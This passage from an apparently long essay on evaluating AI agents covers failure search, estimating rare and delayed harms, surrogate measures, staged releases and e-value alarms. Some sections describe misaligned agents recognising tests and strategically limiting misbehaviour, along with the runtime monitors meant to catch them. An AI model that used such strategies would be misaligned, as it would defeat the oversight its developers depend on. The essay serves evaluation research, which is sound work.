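| To estimate the failure rate, with the network | 750 | 15,000 |

The network reduced the amount of testing needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for the typical driving agent and 3,100 for the typical standing agent. The reductions for estimating the failure rate were only 14-fold and 34-fold, where an estimate counts as good enough if it has a 95 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

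The difference exists because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in proportion to how often it happens. For the estimates, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, choosing starting conditions in proportion to their normal frequency times the square root of the predicted risk. This gives the smallest error if the predictions are right. If the network's predicted risk is too low for some kind of failure, the estimate will often be too low as well. The approach also relies on the final agent failing in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions.

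Automated audits, such as the Petri audits of Chen and colleagues' training methods, now apply directed search to language models. An audit alone can't establish how often a harm will occur in real use, because it doesn't measure how common its scenarios are there. Suppose an audit provokes deception in 30 of 100 conversations. Scenarios like these will lead to deception in 3 of every 10,000 real conversations if they are 1,000 times as common in the audit as in real use, but in 3 of every 10 million if they are a million times as common.

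Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can also be used to estimate their probability, provided the evaluator can calculate the weights. Uesato and colleagues could calculate them because they had written the rules that generated roads and starting positions. An auditor would need to know how likely each invented conversation is in real use, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate that.

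Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare ever to happen in practice and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Forecasts can help decide where to look. When they used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack queries on a fixed budget, they picked the better one 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing whichever model was better more often. The forecasts were right 79 percent of the time when the difference was more than a factor of 100.

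### Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimate

Better estimates help a developer choose among candidates. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent saved during training. In random tests, 36 of them never failed, so the tests could not rank those 36. Using the network, the researchers picked an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

The winner's curse still biases the estimate for the chosen agent, here making the risk look too small. Errors in these methods tend to multiply the true probability instead of adding to it, so the bias can be large. Suppose 150 agents all cause harm once in 10,000 tries, and the estimates are independent and typically wrong by a factor of two. By the expected-maximum formula, the lowest estimate will be about 6 times too low, or 1 in 62,000. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the lowest will be about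 450 times too low, or 1 in 4.5 million. There seems to be no published measurement of this effect for real agents, but it follows from choosing the lowest of many noisy estimates.

The developer therefore needs a new estimate for the winner, and new samples alone may not be enough. Suppose that in eight of the 150 agents, most harmful answers are disguised ones that the less safe version rarely produces. Those eight will usually get estimates about ten times lower than the others, and one of them will probably win. Another 500 samples from the same less safe version would have a 96 percent chance of missing the disguised answers again.

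The second estimate should come from a less safe version that the developer built differently. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running plain sampling alongside the faster method, and using the plain result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, and it can catch harms that the faster method misses but that are common enough for plain sampling to find.

### New wordings, closed models and long tasks

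An accurate probability for one query may be far off for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Some rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 answers directly for the original and another 100 for the rewording with the highest estimated risk. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11 percent of the originals produced a harmful answer, compared with 61 percent of the rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5 and 31 percent. The rewordings had been chosen for their high estimates, but the new samples show that many of them really were riskier.

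Angell and colleagues' method also needs the model's weights to make the less safe version. Developers have these, but outside evaluators usually don't. Like a clean record, the method can't account for harms that the judge never recognises.

The largest gap for agents is that the method has not been tested on long tasks. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that do not reason at length first. They describe how to extend it to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights from every turn, but they did not test this. Multiplying makes the weights much more uneven. Suppose uneven weights at each turn raise the number of samples needed by a factor of 1.5, and the turns are independent. Over 20 turns, the number needed grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which would far outweigh a 10- to 20-fold saving. An agent that works for days may take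 thousands of steps, so evaluators will probably need methods that don't multiply a weight for every step.

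## Harms that arrive after the evaluation ends

A *delayed harm* cannot occur, or nobody can observe it, until the evaluation window has closed. Suppose an agent that runs continuously keeps notes for itself, and after 30 days the notes grow so long that they push out the instruction to ask before deleting files. An evaluator who runs the agent for one day at a time will never see the problem. A *rare harm*, such as one that occurs once in ten million episodes, can occur within the window but is too unlikely to show up there reliably.

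Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agent has a serious flaw. If the flaw causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, a flawed agent has only a 5 percent chance of causing no harm in 30,000 episodes. Seeing no harm in that many episodes therefore lowers the probability of the flaw to about 0.6 percent. But if the flaw can't cause harm before day 30, a flawed agent is as certain as a harmless one to pass every one-day episode, so the probability stays at 10 percent no matter how many one-day episodes the developer runs.

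No multiple-testing correction can distinguish the flawed agent from the harmless one, because corrections use only the evaluation records, and both agents produce the same records. Any test that clears the flawed agent at most 5 percent of the time therefore also clears the harmless one at most 5 percent of the time.

### Turning short runs into evidence about a long one

To estimate the risk on day 30 from one-day runs, the evaluator has to assume something about how risk changes over time. The simplest assumption is a constant *hazard*, meaning that the chance of harm in the next day, given none so far, is always the same. If that chance is *p*, the probability that an agent goes *t* days without harm is (1 − *p*)ᵗ.

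By the rule of three, 3,000 harm-free one-day runs rule out a daily hazard above about 1 in 1,000. If the hazard is constant, the chance of harm within 30 days is then at most 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent. The evaluator could get the same limit from 100 harm-free runs of 30 days each, without assuming anything about the hazard. Both tests use 3,000 days of running time, so assuming a constant hazard shortens the wait by 29 days if the runs are done in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the computing needed.

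The *Weibull* model is a common way to let the hazard change over time. In it, the chance of no harm by day *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls over time if *k* is smaller and rises if it is larger. The table shows what 3,000 clean one-day runs imply for different values of *k*.

| Shape (*k*) | Hazard over time | Upper limit on the chance of harm within 30 days |
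|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 0.8% |
| 1 | Constant | 3% |
| 1.5 | Rises | 15% |
| 2 | Rises faster | 59% |

The one-day runs fit every row equally well. The hazard may rise over time in some agents, because small errors can accumulate in a database that the agent later relies on. An agent may also collect passwords, money or permissions, which would make a mistake on day 60 more damaging than the same mistake on day 1.

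The hazard can also rise suddenly on a particular date or in a new setting. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink during testing. A firmware update later made them reject that ink, and its programmers had set the change to take effect several months after the update.

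### Do agents' hazards stay constant?

The best data on this question concern ordinary task failure. The research organisation METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task the agent completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant hazard fits METR's results fairly well. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-day task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-day task.

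In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted the Weibull model to the data and found shape parameters of about 0.6 for AI agents. That seems reassuring, because it suggests that the longer an agent has gone without failing, the more likely it is to keep going well.

But the average hazard can fall even when no task's hazard does. Suppose half the tasks have a 10 percent chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average hazard starts at 5.5 percent. After 20 hours, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving attempts falls to 2.2 percent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when tasks can differ in difficulty, a success curve with a Weibull shape of 0.6 is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within each task.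 The curve therefore can't rule out the last row of the table.

Running each task several times helps separate differences between tasks from changes within them, but the evaluator must still assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. A small open model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model's success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

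The hazard also rose within the long tasks. If it had been constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For the first model, it was about 50 percentage points lower. These arithmetic mistakes by two small models may be of little help in predicting when a capable agent would cause harm, but they show that a short test can make even the early part of a long run look too safe.

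### What longer evaluations have found

Most agent tests are short. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk on tests in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, Petersson (2026) lists 2,000 turns for the current version and at most 175 for the other benchmarks in the comparison.

An unsafe action can come long after its cause. *OpenART* (2026) searched for situations that lead agents into unsafe behaviour and measured how many actions passed between an agent reading altered information and acting unsafely because of it. Across 10,000 runs, the median was 37 actions, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 66. An evaluator who stopped watching 30 actions after the cause would have missed more than half of these failures. Because the runs came from a deliberate search for failures, the figures don't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

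Other agents can also change an agent's behaviour. Angelo (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the company Emergence AI ran five 15-day simulations of worlds run by AI agents. The company's paper, *Emergence World* (2026), reports that one developer's agents broke no rules when placed only with copies of the same model, but broke a few in a mixed population. Another developer's agents broke somewhat fewer rules in the mixed population. The changes were small and each world was run only once, so chance could explain them. The paper suggests that early behaviour might predict how a world turns out weeks later, but nobody has yet shown this.

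### Agents that recognise a test

A harm can also be impossible during the evaluation window because the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. Waiting longer doesn't help in this case, because the harm depends on the setting rather than on how much time has passed.

In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a coding agent has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. Its developer runs 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never misbehaves in them. A misaligned agent is inclined to misbehave in real use. How much the developer can infer from a clean record depends on what else the developer assumes about the agent.

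| Assumption about a misaligned agent | Chance of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| It misbehaves at random on 1% of tasks | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| It can't tell tests from real use, and misbehaves at the rate that best serves its aims | 27% |
| It always recognises a test | 50% |

In the second case, the misaligned agent does best by misbehaving on about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, it will misbehave about ten times in 10,000 real tasks. Running 10,000 tests instead would leave its chance of passing at about 37 percent but reduce the expected misbehaviour to about one task. More tests therefore still limit the damage, unless the agent expects unmistakable signs of real use often enough that it loses little by behaving well until it sees one.

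Kovařík and colleagues warn that these models are simplified and that evaluators shouldn't read too much into the exact results. But their argument doesn't require an agent with intentions. They describe an experiment in which researchers tried to breed slow-reproducing digital organisms by checking their reproduction rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce quickly everywhere except in those episodes. A search that scores many agents on recognisable tests could select for the same pattern.

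### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

When a harm takes months to appear, the evaluator can look for early signs of it. Medical researchers do this when they judge a cancer drug by the size of tumours instead of waiting to see how long patients live. An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a *surrogate*.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. Let *Y* be the late outcome, *S* the early measurements and *X* the facts known beforehand, such as the type of user. The evaluator first uses older cases, whose late outcomes are known, to calculate the *surrogate index*:

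*m*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].

This is the average late outcome among older cases with those early measurements. The evaluator then runs a short experiment comparing the new agent with the current one and estimates the late effect as

E{ E[*m*(*S*, *X*) | new agent, *X*] − E[*m*(*S*, *X*) | current agent, *X*] }.

If the relationships are linear, the predicted long-term effect is found by multiplying the change in each early measurement by its weight in the older data and adding the results. Suppose that in past releases, each extra unnecessary request for access per 1,000 tasks in the first week was associated with 0.5 more incidents per 1,000 users over six months, and each extra unlogged file change with three more. If a new agent makes four fewer unnecessary requests but one more unlogged change, the predicted effect is 0.5 × (−4) + 3 × 1, or one more incident per 1,000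 users.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- The experiment is a fair comparison, for example because it assigns users to agents at random.
- The early measurements capture the agent's whole effect on the late outcome (*surrogacy*).
- Early measurements predict late outcomes in the same way for the new cases as for the older ones (*comparability*).

Athey and colleagues prove that neither surrogacy nor comparability can be tested with the data used for the estimate. Surrogacy fails for the agent whose notes overflow on day 30. Nothing unusual happens in its first week, so the index would predict no extra harm.

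The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California, using data from three locations to predict the results in a fourth. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35 percent smaller than that of an estimate using the actual nine-year outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates based on a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

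Companies that run websites have the most experience with this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In one analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months 95 percent of the time.

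The exceptions matter more for safety. Facebook once showed a random group of users a feed with fewer adjustments to push down clickbait and other low-quality content. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A developer who judged the change by the first month would have adopted it and reduced long-term activity.

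Choosing the winner of a large search by surrogates increases this risk. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds a link between users' activity on day 7 and on day 60, then starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the link no longer holds. A search over 150 agents might similarly find one that logs every file change and still does something dangerous that nobody measured in past releases.

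A developer would also have trouble collecting the older data. Companies usually end obviously bad experiments early, so they have few records of the long-term effects of bad changes. Developers would presumably withdraw dangerous agents early too. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces well-run long experiments, although even a few can show whether a surrogate is any good.

### Starting the agent in a later state

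If a harm depends on what has built up by day 30, evaluators may not have to wait 30 days. They can start the agent with the notes, files, permissions and unfinished work it would have by then. A one-day run could then reveal a problem such as overflowing notes.

Real records are a good source of later states. Williams and colleagues did something similar for chatbots by having a new model continue real conversations. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine tests, has put agents in charge of real businesses, and Petersson describes turning their operating histories into repeatable evaluations. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes safety incidents involving seven real vending machines run by agents, and these incidents could suggest states worth testing.

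Some evidence suggests that the starting state matters. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did extremely well on single-turn tests, but many drifted from their goals under pressure from earlier material in a long task. An agent could also pick up this drift from another agent's history. The paper recommends long simulations before release.

The later state has to be realistic. In Zhao's experiments, longer inputs made the same steps harder, so a short summary of the first 29 days could make day 30 look too safe. A history written by a different agent may also omit errors the new agent tends to make. The evaluator can only build states that somebody has thought of or recorded. As with automated audits, the evaluator can't estimate the probability of harm from the results without knowing how often each state arises in real use.

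### Releasing in stages, with an alarm

A developer can also release the agent to a small group first and watch for harm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that checking an ordinary p-value every day would make false alarms too common. E-values can be checked constantly without this problem, and this time the gambler bets that the agent is unsafe.

Suppose the developer releases 500 agents for 100 days and will accept at most one harm per 10,000 agent-days. The developer particularly wants to catch a rate of 1 in 1,000. The alarm works as follows:

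1. Start with $1.
2. For each agent-day with a harm, multiply the money by 0.001/0.0001, or 10.
3. For each agent-day without one, multiply it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991.
4. Sound the alarm if the money reaches $20.

If the chance of harm never exceeds the limit, whatever has happened before, the chance of ever sounding a false alarm is at most 1/20.

This rule is slow to catch delayed harms. Suppose the 500 agents cause no harm for 30 days and then cause one harm a day. Each day without harm reduces the money by 36 percent, leaving about $0.0000014 after day 30. Each later day multiplies it by about 6.4, and the alarm sounds on day 39, after nine harms.

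The developer can do better by splitting the dollar into 100 cents and starting to bet with one new cent each day. The cents first bet around day 30 have lost little or nothing when the harms begin, so the total passes $20 on day 34, after four harms. The limit on false alarms is still 5 percent. Statisticians have also developed *e-detectors*, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* mentions as a tool for detecting such changes.

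Similar alarms can monitor a single run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that scores an agent's work after every step and compares the scores with those typical of successful and unsuccessful runs. Its guarantee is exact only if the developer knows both patterns of scores exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate them from past runs, which weakens the guarantee.

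These guarantees can fail badly on real data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used an alarm of this family to decide when to adjust systems that forecast things like weather and traffic. The alarm should have sounded in at most about seven of 135 clean runs, on average, but it sounded in all of them. Its guarantee requires that the order of the data not matter, and in the real data the order did matter. E-detectors also failed in all 135 runs. The automatic response to the alarms also harmed the forecasts, sometimes making them much worse than with no alarm.

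The rule for the 500 agents allows the days to differ, provided the chance of harm stays below the limit even on unusual days. A single outage that makes all 500 agents fail together could set off a false alarm. Han and Qu's results suggest testing both the alarm and the response on clean data before relying on them.

Staging helps most when the harm depends on how long each agent has been running. Suppose the developer releases a million more agents on day 21. The alarm sounds on day 34, and the new agents won't reach their own 31st day until day 51, which leaves 16 days to fix or withdraw them. If the harm instead depends on the calendar date, all the agents start causing harm together and the small group gives no warning. If the first harm is catastrophic, the alarm comes too late to prevent it.

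### Payment dates that move with performance

A staged release needs a rule for when to expand. A related problem in finance is deciding when to pay a fund manager who may be hiding a tail risk. Foster and Young showed that deferring payment to a fixed date doesn't solve that problem.

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, model investors who learn about a manager's skill from returns, and a manager who can secretly gamble to look more skilled. Gambling is most tempting for impatient managers and for those whose good reputation would bring in much more money to manage. It can mislead investors only for a while, because true skill eventually shows. Makarov and Plantin therefore propose contracts that delay payment, with the date depending on the manager's cumulative performance. The contracts also keep the promised payment at least as valuable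 as what the manager could earn elsewhere, so that the manager has no reason to renegotiate.

For an agent, the closest counterpart to payment is probably wider release or more freedom to act. The developer could expand either one when the evidence reaches a set level instead of on a planned date. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 with the half-bet method, 500 agents would need to run for about 120 days without harm. One harm would move the date to about day 148. The rule should also set a minimum running time for each agent, because 30,000 agents could collect the same 60,000 agent-days in two days, which would provide no evidence about how agents behave on day 30.

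This rule would screen agents, but it might not deter harmful behaviour. Makarov and Plantin's contract works because managers want the money and change their behaviour to get it. Making wider release depend on a clean record won't stop an agent that skips a safety check out of habit, and an agent that is deliberately waiting for more freedom might wait longer. The people who run the search do respond to incentives, so a company could make their bonuses depend on how the agent performs after release, with payment dates that move as its record grows. That would give them a reason to look for delayed harms before choosing an agent. No published study seems to have tested either arrangement, and both rely on harms coming to light while there is still time to act.
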